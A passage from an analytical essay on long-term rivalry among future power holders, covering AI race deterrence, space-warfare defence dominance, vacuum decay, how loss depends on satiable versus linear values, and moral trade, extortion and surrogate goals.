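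In both proposals, a bid for dominance invites attack. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and his colleagues want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. A declining power could sabotage its rival, which would be less destructive than war, and slowing the rival could prevent the sudden shift in power that makes war attractive. But the sabotage has to come before the rival's decisive advance, and an outsider may not know when that is. A state might start the war it wanted to avoid by attacking too early, or lose the chance to stop its rival by waiting too long. Inspections would therefore help deterrence too, by reducing false alarms.

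If the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, a race run to the end would probably not leave a multipolar future. People who want many power holders would then have a reason to prevent the race beyond the waste it would cause.

Rivals made some attempts at restraint in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Later that month the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Six American technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal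 force, and the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing.

These steps could make rivals better informed, and evaluators who reported on precautions might help companies trust one another. But none of the agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI or penalises a party that breaks its commitments. They are evidence that rivals will talk and accept some scrutiny, but only weak evidence that they would hold back if they thought they could win.

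## Whether territory in space can be defended cheaply

Rivals that settle space without a war still have to live beside one another. If defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing one, a condition known as defence dominance, each owner can set aside a small share of its resources for defence and use the rest as it likes. Otherwise, owners must keep arming for as long as anyone can reach them.

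Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 units. If its owner can spend 1 unit on defences that an attacker would need 150 units to overcome, nobody who wants the galaxy for its resources will attack. But if each unit spent on attack cancels a unit of defence, the owner and attacker are back in the raffle, where equal rivals spend 25 units each. They must also spend again whenever their weapons wear out.

Even a small regular use of resources adds up. An owner that uses one part in a million of its original resources on defence every million years will have used 15 per cent of them in 150 billion years, when cosmic expansion separates the galaxy groups. The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to the same group, so expansion will never separate their owners.

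### Hitting a moving target

The most detailed case that defenders would mostly have the advantage is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who warns that he is not a physicist. He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each side commands the energy of its whole galaxy, and the two have equal technology.

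The attacker's fastest weapon is light. The attacker could surround its stars with energy collectors and combine their output into a beam of about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second (Millidge's figure of ten microseconds is a slip). The defender would get no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam.

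Millidge also underestimates how large the equipment must be. He suggests mirrors thousands of kilometres wide, but by his own figures for telescopes, focusing the beam on a spot 300 kilometres wide at this distance would take an array about 50 million kilometres wide. The error matters little for an attack on a planet, because an array 3,000 kilometres wide would spread the beam over 5 million kilometres and could still destroy the Earth within minutes.

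Anything that can dodge is much harder to hit. The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a habitat changes its velocity by 100 metres per second in the meantime, it could be anywhere in a disc more than three light years across. A beam wide enough to cover the disc would be only a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth. A narrow beam that moved to a new spot a thousand times a second would take longer than the present age of the universe to search the disc. But if the habitat changed its velocity by only 1 metre per second, the attacker could cover every possible position with a beam about a thousand times as bright as sunlight.

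Projectiles can follow a moving target because they carry sensors and engines. But they are slower than light, so a defender that sees the launch has time to prepare. The table shows how much time the defender has.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion (multiple of rest energy) | Warning from 2.5 million light years away | Warning from 10 light years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 278,000 years | 13 months |
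| 0.99 | 6.1 | 25,000 years | 37 days |
| 0.9999 | 70 | 250 years | 9 hours |

The defender only has to make a projectile miss, not destroy it. If a one-tonne projectile is a year from impact, a sideways push of 1 metre per second will move it more than 30,000 kilometres off course, over twice the width of the Earth. Light striking it from the side could provide that push with less than a hundred-millionth of the projectile's energy of motion. The projectile would steer to correct its course, so the defender would also have to blind its sensors or burn off its engines. Much of the light would miss, but the defender has a very large margin of energy.

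An invading fleet is at an even greater disadvantage because it has to slow down. It must carry the fuel for braking all the way, and its exhaust would point towards the defender for thousands of years. On arrival, the fleet would face an established industry while its own supplies were millions of light years away.

### Surprise and numbers

An attacker would do better to combine projectiles with beams. In the plan Millidge describes, the attacker launches the projectiles first, so that both arrive together. At nine tenths of light speed, the projectiles need a head start of 278,000 years. The beams destroy the lasers and sensors the attacker has located, leaving fewer to deflect the projectiles.

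The warning times in the table apply only if the defender sees the launch, which it might not. The attacker could hide launches among its ordinary industrial activity and keep the projectiles cold and dark. If a projectile were travelling at nine tenths of light speed, and the first light the defender detected from it had left it a light year away, the defender would have about 41 days before impact. Millidge expects sensors far outside the galaxy to favour the defender, but does not consider this guaranteed.

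An attacker could also overwhelm a defence by sending more projectiles than it could stop. Millidge suggests that the lasers around one star might stop as many as a thousand projectiles a second, or about 86 million a day. If a trillion arrived in a day, the defender would need more than 11,000 such stars within range. Once the defences had gaps, self-copying probes could settle in the wreckage and build their own beam weapons, which would fire across thousands of light years instead of millions.

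The essayist Gwern lists four conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War. Attacks could come from everywhere at once, each would be devastating, nobody could stop them, and the victim would not see them in time to respond. Beams meet all four conditions against a civilisation that lives around its stars, though they can do much less to one that has already dispersed.

Millidge concludes that conquering a prepared galaxy would use more resources than the attacker could gain from it. He makes exceptions for attackers who hate their neighbours more than they want resources, and for attacks on young civilisations that have not yet built their defences. He assumes that the two sides are about equal, but greater wealth would not by itself make conquest worthwhile. An owner of a thousand galaxies could spend 150 units of resources to take a galaxy worth 100, but it would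 still lose 50.

### Where defence is weakest

How easily territory in space can be defended depends largely on distance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that the balance between offence and defence usually describes two particular parties and a particular territory, not the world as a whole. Millidge expects defenders to have only a small advantage if the rivals are neighbouring solar systems or share a galaxy. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says that war looks unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. At the largest distances, he expects defence to dominate.

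Ten thousand power holders could each own about two million galaxies, so most of their territory would be far from any border. But they would all start in one solar system, where attackers have the greatest advantage. Even if defence between galaxies takes few resources, that will not help a holder that loses a war before its probes leave.

Besides building weapons and sensors, Millidge's defender has to take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats. It will collect energy less efficiently than it could around fixed stars, and some of its minds will think more slowly because its computers can't be packed closely together. It has to disperse before any attack, because beams give no warning. Nobody has estimated how much value this would lose. Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument for 80,000 Hours in 2026, concludes that probably not many resources will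 be wasted in the long run. That may be true of resources destroyed in war, but it leaves out what owners lose by arranging their whole civilisation to survive one.

### One rough estimate

The only published estimate of the overall odds found so far is in a comment under the talk in which Carlsmith discussed locust values. The commenter thought defence dominance "in most respects" was about 80 per cent likely, so leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

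The assumption in this calculation is that locusts destroy nothing if defence is cheap and everything if it is not. If they destroyed only half the value when defence is not cheap, the expected loss would be 10 per cent. If they still destroyed everything in that case, but defenders lost 5 per cent of the value by dispersing when defence is cheap, the expected loss would be 24 per cent.

When asked for reasons, the commenter said that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can defend them with a small fraction of the resources they contain. This is much the same reasoning as Millidge's, but without the calculations. The same discussion raised the possibility that the most efficient large structures could not dodge fast enough, in which case defence would take a large share of those resources. The 80 per cent is therefore one person's judgement rather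 than a measurement.

Carlsmith says in the talk that people often tell him they are confident space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he expects an arms race that no treaty could end, because locusts would enjoy building the weapons. The commenter agreed that locusts would need serious restraint if defending territory took a lot of resources, and for as long as nobody knew whether it did.

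### A galaxy in permanent conflict

In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that colonising space would probably lead to endless conflict. Colonists would develop into many species with different minds, religions and politics. Torres drew on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power over them live in a state of war even when they aren't fighting, because each must always be ready to fight. Civilisations in space would therefore live in constant anxiety between wars, and some might have weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Torres saw the suffering this would cause as a reason not to colonise space.

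Milan Ćirković, one of the three proposers of the aestivation hypothesis, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that aggression and attachment to territory come from natural selection, and that beings no longer subject to it would probably lose them. This is his weakest point, because the leaders in Fearon's model go to war without aggressive instincts. Ćirković accepts that goals and ideologies can also divide people, but says that anyone who expects these to cause constant war has to show that they would.

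He is more convincing about weapons. Pulling all the Milky Way's stars away from one another would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns. That is a tiny part of a galaxy's mass, but no known process could release the energy in this way. Scattering the stars would also take tens of millions of years and might leave the enemy's industry intact.

Ćirković argues that defenders have an overwhelming advantage in ordinary warfare unless the attackers have far better technology. Defenders facing defeat could also destroy everything in their system except the star. Suppose an attacker would have to spend 30 units to capture a system worth 100. If the defenders can destroy all but 20 units before they lose, the attacker ends up 10 units worse off and has no reason to attack. The threat is believable because defenders who are about to lose everything lose nothing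 more by carrying it out. It is less believable if they hope for mercy or would rather let their enemy use the resources than destroy them.

Such a threat will not deter an attacker that wants the system empty. Sandberg gives the example of a civilisation that cares only about preventing suffering and wants to take resources away from a neighbour it thinks is causing pain. The threat also does little against an attacker that can take stars apart, since the star holds nearly all the mass. Ćirković replies that such an attacker could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere, even if colonists had already claimed 99 per cent of the galaxy. This is a good reason to expect peace, but only while some stars remain unclaimed.

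Ćirković also observes that people will become more diverse even if they stay on Earth, where their enemies will be much closer. If diversity leads to war, Torres's argument would justify suppressing it on Earth too, which Ćirković finds repugnant.

Torres may still be right about the anxiety, since owners who believe that attack is easy will arm whether or not it is. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that this is already happening in Earth orbit, where states are in a wasteful arms race because they mistakenly believe that attackers have the advantage. Owners of galaxies would understand the physics better, but they might never have seen a war between galaxies.

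### Harms that no defence can stop

Some dangers would threaten every owner, however well each defended its territory. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists several that might destroy a galactic civilisation, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its most stable state. A sufficiently violent event might then tip a small region into a more stable state, creating a bubble inside which the laws of physics would be different. The bubble would grow at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or stop it.

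Stone argues that without extremely widespread and effective government, some such catastrophe is almost inevitable, because every independent settlement adds another chance of it. Suppose 100,000 settlements each have a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a catastrophe in any thousand years. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent in the first thousand years, 63 per cent within 10,000 years and over 99 per cent within 50,000. This calculation assumes that the catastrophe is physically possible, that the settlements act independently and that they never become more careful. If they all inherited the same firm aversion to such experiments, more settlements would add little risk.

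Distance offers some protection even against vacuum decay, which Sandberg calls "only a local problem" because cosmic expansion puts distant galaxies out of its reach. But a bubble of decay that started on Earth today could eventually reach every galaxy that a probe launched today could reach, and so everything people could ever own. A bubble that started more than halfway to the edge of that region would never reach us, but it could still destroy many other galaxies.

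No one knows whether vacuum decay is possible. Ćirković calls the claim that our vacuum is unstable pure speculation, because physicists do not yet have the complete theory needed to settle it. The commenter who gave the 80 per cent figure thought it about 40 per cent likely that someone could trigger something like vacuum decay, based on what well-informed people had reported. The commenter counted this risk separately from defence dominance, because vacuum decay wins nobody any resources, so the 20 per cent loss does not include it. Stone later gave a probability of between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day", that dangers on this scale are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation.

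## How the loss depends on whether values can be satisfied

A race that burns half the stars halves the value of the future only for someone who thinks we can do twice as much good with twice as many stars. Someone who wants good lives for everyone in a single galaxy might think almost nothing was lost. We therefore learn little from an estimate such as the 20 per cent loss from unchecked locusts until we know how value grows with resources.

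### One loss on different scales

Suppose a future can have up to 10²² usable stars. On a linear view, its value is proportional to the number of stars, so burning half of them loses half the value. On a logarithmic view, each doubling of the number of stars adds the same amount of value. Going from one star to 10²² takes 73 doublings. If a future with one star has zero value, burning half of the 10²² stars undoes one of those doublings, which loses 1.4 per cent of the value.

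A bounded view has a ceiling that no number of stars can exceed. In one simple version, the value as a share of the ceiling is

n / (n + k)

where k is the number of stars that gets halfway there. The table sets k at one average galaxy, or 500 billion stars.

| Stars burnt | Value lost on a linear view (%) | On a logarithmic view (%) | On a bounded view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 | 0.2 | Almost 0 |
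| Half | 50 | 1.4 | Almost 0 |
| 99 per cent | 99 | 9.1 | Almost 0 |
| All but one galaxy | Almost 100 | 47 | 50 |

The logarithmic figures depend on where zero value is set. If it is set at one galaxy instead of one star, only 34 doublings separate zero from the maximum, and burning half the stars loses 2.9 per cent of the maximum value.

These percentages also measure how much risk someone should accept to prevent the waste. *No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses gambles to define how much better one future is than another. By that definition, someone with a linear view would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to stop a race certain to burn half the stars. To stop the same race, someone with the logarithmic view would accept at most a 1.4 per cent chance of ending up with one star, and someone with the bounded view about one chance in 20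 billion. A linear view could therefore justify a dangerous attempt to impose a common authority, but the bounded view almost never could.

### Who has a reason to race

The same difference affects what power holders do. Suppose ten thousand of them have divided the galaxies equally, two million each. One of them could try to double its share, but that might start a war that would leave it with a single star. If its values are linear, the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of ruin is below 50 per cent. With logarithmic values the limit is 1.6 per cent, and with the bounded values in the table it is one in four million.

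Most people seem closer to the cautious end. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) suggests that most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

Satiable values do less to prevent a race for territory that burns fuel without endangering anyone. A holder that would hardly miss a million galaxies would also hardly mind burning them, and it might still benefit slightly from more territory. It might also race out of fear, since a neighbour that doubled its territory could later threaten the one galaxy the holder cares about. But the holder has little to gain from the race itself, and would agree to stop in exchange for very little.

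The most determined racers would therefore be holders with linear values. Unless they are locusts, they are also the ones who would regard the burnt galaxies as a large loss. How much the waste matters to anyone else depends on what the racers would have done with the galaxies. If they would all have made paperclips, someone who wanted flourishing societies would lose almost nothing when the galaxies burnt.

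### What the very rich would want

Some evidence suggests that most people today want only a limited amount of money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Depending on the country, between 8 and 39 per cent of people wanted as much as they could get. The largest option was $100 billion, and fewer than a quarter chose it, according to the researchers' own account of the survey, CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

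Some economists objected that people always find new things to want as they grow richer, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues based on a long American survey. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?* that the earlier analyses relied on highly selective parts of the survey data.

Even if they are right, the survey is weak evidence about what people would want done with galaxies. People were imagining a human life at today's prices, in which nobody can buy another ten thousand years or a thousand copies of themselves. They were also thinking of their own lives, and someone who needs only $10 million might still have strong views about what should fill the universe. Wanting as much as possible also doesn't make a person's values linear, because more is always better on a logarithmic view too. The minority with unlimited wants may matter more than the majority,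 because they tended to value power and success and so may be more likely to end up holding power.

Great wealth can also change which of a person's aims determines their spending. Suppose someone cares about comfort and, very slightly, about owning galaxies. After they have spent c units on comfort, one more unit adds 1/c to their satisfaction. A unit spent on galaxies always adds a millionth. They will therefore spend their first million units on comfort and everything after that on galaxies. Until they have more than a million, nobody could tell from their spending that they care about galaxies. With two million they spend half on galaxies, and with a billion they spend 99.9 per cent.

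Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to examine the hope that people will become altruistic once they have satisfied their own needs. It argues that most resources will probably go to whichever desires are slowest to satiate, and these might be selfish. People might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for their own sake. They might also want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If both rivals wanted this, no number could satisfy them both, which would make a race especially bad.

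Today's billionaires are weak evidence for this concern. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought concludes that much greater wealth might not make people proportionally more generous. But we can't tell from these figures what billionaires ultimately want, since they may be reinvesting much of the rest to spend or give away later.

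Reflection could make linear views more common too, especially if AI systems helped people think through their values. Bostrom and colleagues add that people have more reason to care about distant resources if they expect to live for an extremely long time, or if their society is stable enough for decisions made now to have predictable effects in the far future.

Forethought roughly guesses that altruists of the kind it hopes for are ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If those altruists all have linear preferences, about one person in ten has such preferences. Ten thousand holders would then include a thousand potential racers. If their aims all conflicted, the raffle formula implies that they would try to burn 99.9 per cent of a prize's value.

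Another reason to settle the rules early is that, as Forethought points out, bargaining now could give many people most of what they want by satisfying the wants that satiate quickly. Once people were rich enough to have satisfied those wants anyway, they would have only their linear wants left to bargain over.

### Whether a modest future could be nearly ideal

Even if holders of power are easily satisfied, they may be wrong about how good their future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, with no war and very little suffering. They ask whether it would have at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If it would, and it needs only one solar system, rivals could waste almost everything else and the future would still be mostly great.

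On a linear view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of matter to be much better than nearly all others. If so, achieving most of the possible value on a linear view would require almost all resources to go to some very specific use. Misusing resources could then lose much more value than burning them in a race. If holders of power burn half the galaxies and use the rest perfectly, they lose 50 per cent of the value. If they burn none but get a hundredth of the possible value from each, they lose 99 per cent.

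But linear views imply that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people would reject this, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling.

The loss depends heavily on what the ceiling on value applies to. Suppose it applies to the whole universe, whose value is 1 − 1/N when it contains N units of flourishing. If distant alien civilisations have already created a million units, adding five more raises the value almost exactly half as much as adding ten. The universe may be so large that everything humans could ever add would be tiny by comparison. If so, value rises almost linearly with what humans add, and burning half the stars loses about half of what humanity could have contributed.

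A view that puts a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this result, but it can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few plausible views make a mostly great future easy to achieve.

Their argument shows that giving a consistent account of satiable values is harder than it first appears. It covers only views that can rank every pair of futures, and many people's values may not do that. It also gives little guidance on how common satiable values will be, since holders of power may act on inconsistent values.

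### When harm matters more than burnt matter

War can cause suffering as well as waste, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining bads with goods. One approach caps the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts the bads from the goods. Suppose each cap is 1, and one star's worth of either gets halfway to its cap. If a civilisation fills all 10²² stars with flourishing except for one that is full of misery, the goods come to almost 1 and the bads to 0.5, which leaves a total of slightly less than 0.5. On this view, a war that left a single star system in misery would lose about half the possible value, while a peaceful race that burnt 99 per cent of the stars would lose almost nothing.

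The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the ceiling to what remains. One miserable star then makes almost no difference. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of flourishing, adding one happy star system would raise the total from zero to half the maximum. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this strange. They consider separate ceilings for goods and bads more natural, and think the badness of suffering may have no limit.

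Harms can also outweigh goods on a linear view. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go to carrying out threats, and the rest are put to good use. If each unit of harm counts ten times as much as a unit of good, the future keeps 89 per cent of its possible value. If it counts a hundred times as much, the future is slightly worse than nothing. Forethought worries about this partly because some harms may take fewer resources to produce than the goods needed to offset them. It says it has not studied threats closely and that little public research exists, because people who learn about threats may be more likely to make them. So there is no good estimate of how much harm threats would do.

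Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might even welcome the burning of uninhabited stars, since nobody could later suffer there. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on some views of this kind, widespread settlement is itself a catastrophe. For someone with such values, the harm from rivalry would depend almost entirely on wars, threats and how the settlers treated one another.

### When nobody is sure which view is right

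Someone who is unsure between a linear and a bounded view could average the two, weighting each by its probability of being correct. This method gives more influence to views on which more is at stake. Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* applies it to the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and to rivals, including views on which each extra life adds less than the last. In the cases they study, the total view decides the outcome once the population is large enough, provided it has any probability above zero of being correct.

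The result depends on how we put the different views on a common scale. Suppose someone gives the linear view a 10 per cent chance and the bounded view 90 per cent, and rivals burn half the stars. If we set the value of a future with no waste at 1 on both views, the average loss is 5 per cent. If we instead set the value of the first star at 1 on both views, and the bounded view's ceiling at 2, a future with no waste is worth 10²² on the linear view and almost 2 on the bounded one. The average loss is then almost exactly 50 per cent, even if the linear view has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

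MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the first scale. In the 1920s astronomers began to learn that the universe people might affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using that scale would have had to cut the linear view's influence on decisions about Earth to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more influence than the bounded ones, though they do not press this conclusion. They also mention the reply that, if we did not know how large the universe was, a linear view would matter most in universes with far more to gain than ours, so a fair division of influence might give it very little here.

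Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would reject the method because the total view dominates. A simpler rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely. In the example, that is the bounded view, on which the burnt stars hardly matter. But when there are many views, the most likely one might have only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and the rule would ignore all the others, even if they all implied an enormous loss. Without an accepted way to compare the stakes across views, a single average mostly reflects the choice of scale, so it is clearest to state the loss separately for linear and satiable values.

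## Whether trade among differing values makes up for the losses

A power holder who wants one galaxy and another who wants as many as possible can both get nearly everything they want from the same universe. They may have to trade first, because the one who wants little might own half the universe. If such trades bring large enough gains, a future with many power holders could waste a lot and still turn out well by the standards of most of them.

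*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the paper's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he could give up meat without much trouble. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and gives about $100 a year to reduce it. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, and neither has changed their moral views.

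### One galaxy for one side, the rest for the other

Forethought describes a much larger trade in *Convergence and Compromise*, with a result much like that of the auction in its model of many holders. A majority who want a fairly familiar kind of utopia take the Milky Way, and a smaller group who want as much wellbeing as possible take every other galaxy within reach.

Suppose two holders each begin with half of every galaxy. One has linear values and wants as many galaxies as possible. The other has satiable values and cares only about the Milky Way, a hundredth of which would give them half of what they want. On the bounded formula used earlier, n/(n + k) with k at 0.01, half the Milky Way gives the satiable holder 98 per cent of what they want, and all of it gives them 99 per cent.

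| | Satiable holder gets (%) | Linear holder gets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half of every galaxy | 98 | 50 |
| They trade | 99 | Almost 100 |
| They trade, but a race has burnt half the distant galaxies | 99 | 50 |

For the linear holder, this trade makes up for the loss of half the universe. The satiable holder doesn't notice the loss at all.

The linear holder can gain even more if it starts with less. One that began with 1 per cent of every galaxy could achieve almost a hundred times as much by trading. But the satiable holder would then gain only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so it might not bother to trade, or might demand a great deal in return. Forethought expects AI advisers to make deals so easy to find and conclude that even small gains would be worth trading for.

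Holders can also trade because they have different attitudes to risk. Distant galaxies may already belong to aliens. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a cluster of 20 galaxies is unowned, a linear holder values a claim to it at two galaxies and would give up one certain galaxy for it, while a satiable holder would rather have the certain one. In its article on moral public goods, Forethought expects people with satiable values to trade away most of their resources in this way. Linear holders would then own nearly everything, and most remaining trade would be among themselves.

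### When both sides want everything

Two linear holders have much less to offer each other. Suppose each owns one galaxy, and one wants bliss while the other wants wisdom. If each uses only its own galaxy, each gets 1 unit of what it wants. They could instead fill both galaxies with minds that are both blissful and wise, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If a hybrid galaxy achieves a fraction h of the best possible result by each holder's standard, each holder gets 2h, so they gain only if h is above one half. Even a perfect hybrid would only double what each gets. A hundred holders could gain a hundredfold, but they would need something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards at once.

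Small adjustments might be easier. If the bliss lover could achieve 20 per cent of the possible wisdom in its galaxy by giving up 1 per cent of the bliss there, and the other holder could do the reverse, each would end up with 1.19 units. But if the best use of matter on each view is very specific, even a small change might ruin it.

Similar views don't necessarily make a deal easier. Two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, can't combine their goals, and each could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist. The holders of power who lose most from a race are therefore often those with the least to gain from trading with one another.

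### Goods that everyone values a little

Linear holders might do much better if they all cared slightly about the same thing. Forethought's article imagines people who each value copies of themselves, which nobody else wants, and also value flourishing societies a little, whoever creates them. Each person's satisfaction is

x + m · y

where x is what that person spends on copies, y is what everyone together spends on flourishing societies, and m is a small number. Suppose there are N people with one galaxy each. If all of them make copies, each gets 1. If they all pool their galaxies, y equals N and each gets m · N. Pooling is therefore worthwhile for them only if N is at least 1/m.

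If m is one in a thousand, a million people who pool their galaxies get 1,000 each instead of 1. If only 500 people pooled theirs, each would get 0.5, so they would rather make copies. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, which is one reason it sees benefits from adding holders up to about a million.

People might also prefer to pool with a smaller group. Someone who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as the good of everyone would rather join a billion compatriots than all ten billion people, because 100 times a billion is more than ten billion.

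Pooling is hard to sustain because each person gains by leaving the pooling to others. If one of the million keeps a galaxy for copies while the rest pool theirs, that person gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000. If everyone does the same, they each get 1.

A contract to fund a shared good could be written to take effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody can rely on others to pay. But if each of a million people had a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, perhaps by mistake, the chance that they all signed would be only about one in 22,000. A contract that needed only 90 per cent of them would survive some refusals, but each person would expect it to succeed or fail whether or not they signed. People who could edit their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about the good to avoid being asked to pay for it.

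Forethought has found no voluntary scheme that reliably solves this, and for now it favours taxation by one government or a few. It warns against a future with millions of independent powers and no way to make them contribute. A government that could tax every holder of power would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the largest gains from trade may not be available in a future where no one can force the holders of power to contribute.

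Without a way to coordinate, many holders of power can do worse than one. Suppose there are a million galaxies, and a person needs only one to satisfy all their private wants. A sole ruler who cared at all about flourishing societies would use the other 999,999 for them. A million people with one galaxy each would each use theirs for private wants. But if private wants never ran out, the sole ruler would use no galaxies for flourishing societies either.

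The argument also assumes that people buy more of a shared good when pooling makes it cheaper. Today, people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others seldom give a larger share of their income. If future holders of power also spend a fixed share whatever the price, pooling won't change how much they give. They could also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

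### How extortion differs from trade

Ord worries that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that moral trade would do more harm than good overall, because people would stop making offers if they came to believe their offers made things worse. That protection is weaker against a party that makes a threat without waiting for an offer.

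Suppose a holder who cares about animals has 100 galaxies full of flourishing life. A neighbour who doesn't care about animals demands 20 of them and threatens to fill one of its own galaxies with suffering animals if the owner refuses. The owner considers that suffering as bad as losing 30 galaxies. Refusing would leave it with the equivalent of 70 and giving in would leave it with 80, so it gives in if it believes the threat. Either way, it ends up with less than the 100 it would have had without the neighbour. A threat therefore differs from an offer to trade, which the recipient can turn down and be no worse off than if they had never met the other party.

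The neighbour would rather be paid than carry out the threat. But as with war, bargaining can fail, for instance if the owner thinks the neighbour is bluffing, and both sides then lose.

Harms may count for much more than goods, so carrying out even a few threats could cancel all the gains from trade. If 1 per cent of all resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancelled 49 units of good, the linear holder in the earlier table would be back at the 50 per cent it had before trading.

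Extortion also moves resources towards whoever is willing to make threats. Forethought suspects that people with good values would be less willing to make them, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat. Pooling may add to the danger, because a single threat can target everyone who fears the same thing. Forethought doesn't expect this danger to outweigh the benefits of pooling for the people in the group, but it could outweigh them for someone who cares mainly about preventing harm.

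*Convergence and Compromise* reaches different conclusions for different moral views about whether trade is likely to lead to a mostly great future, meaning one that achieves most of the possible value. The table shows the conclusion for each view.

| How goods and harms count | If holders carry out some threats | If nobody can carry out threats |
|---|---|---|
| One ceiling on goods minus harms; harms don't weigh especially heavily | Likely | Yes |
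| One ceiling on goods minus harms; harms weigh heavily | Unlikely | Yes |
| Separate totals for goods and harms, with a ceiling on goods | Unlikely; perhaps worse than nothing | Yes |
| No ceiling; harms don't weigh especially heavily | Uncertain | Probably not |
| No ceiling; harms weigh heavily | Unlikely | Probably not |

Preventing threats thus changes the answer on some satiable views but matters much less on linear ones, where the main obstacle is the lack of good hybrids. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this uses a lot of resources, and giving a small share of everything to views that are easy to satisfy, since this would be nearly ideal on those views and take little from anyone else.

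In his summary of the argument in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he thinks the most likely route to a near-best future is trade among groups of whom only some have good values. Even so, he guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value. Arguments such as those about trade persuaded him to raise this figure from below 1 per cent. He says the estimate sets aside the risk of futures with vast amounts of suffering.

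### Giving threats a harmless target

Even if nobody can stop threats, it might be possible to make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. A party adds a surrogate goal to its aims, which is a strong dislike of something that doesn't otherwise matter, and hopes that extorters will threaten that instead. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The neighbour would then threaten to make the sphere, and if bargaining failed, the result would be a sphere rather than suffering animals.

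Suppose the owner of the 100 galaxies gives in to its neighbour's threat nine times in ten, and the neighbour carries out the threat the other time. Without a surrogate goal, the owner keeps the equivalent of 79 galaxies on average. A surrogate goal removes the suffering and raises that average to 82, judged by what the owner originally cared about, but the owner still loses the other 18 to extortion. Baumann accepts that the method doesn't prevent such losses and says holders would need other defences against them.

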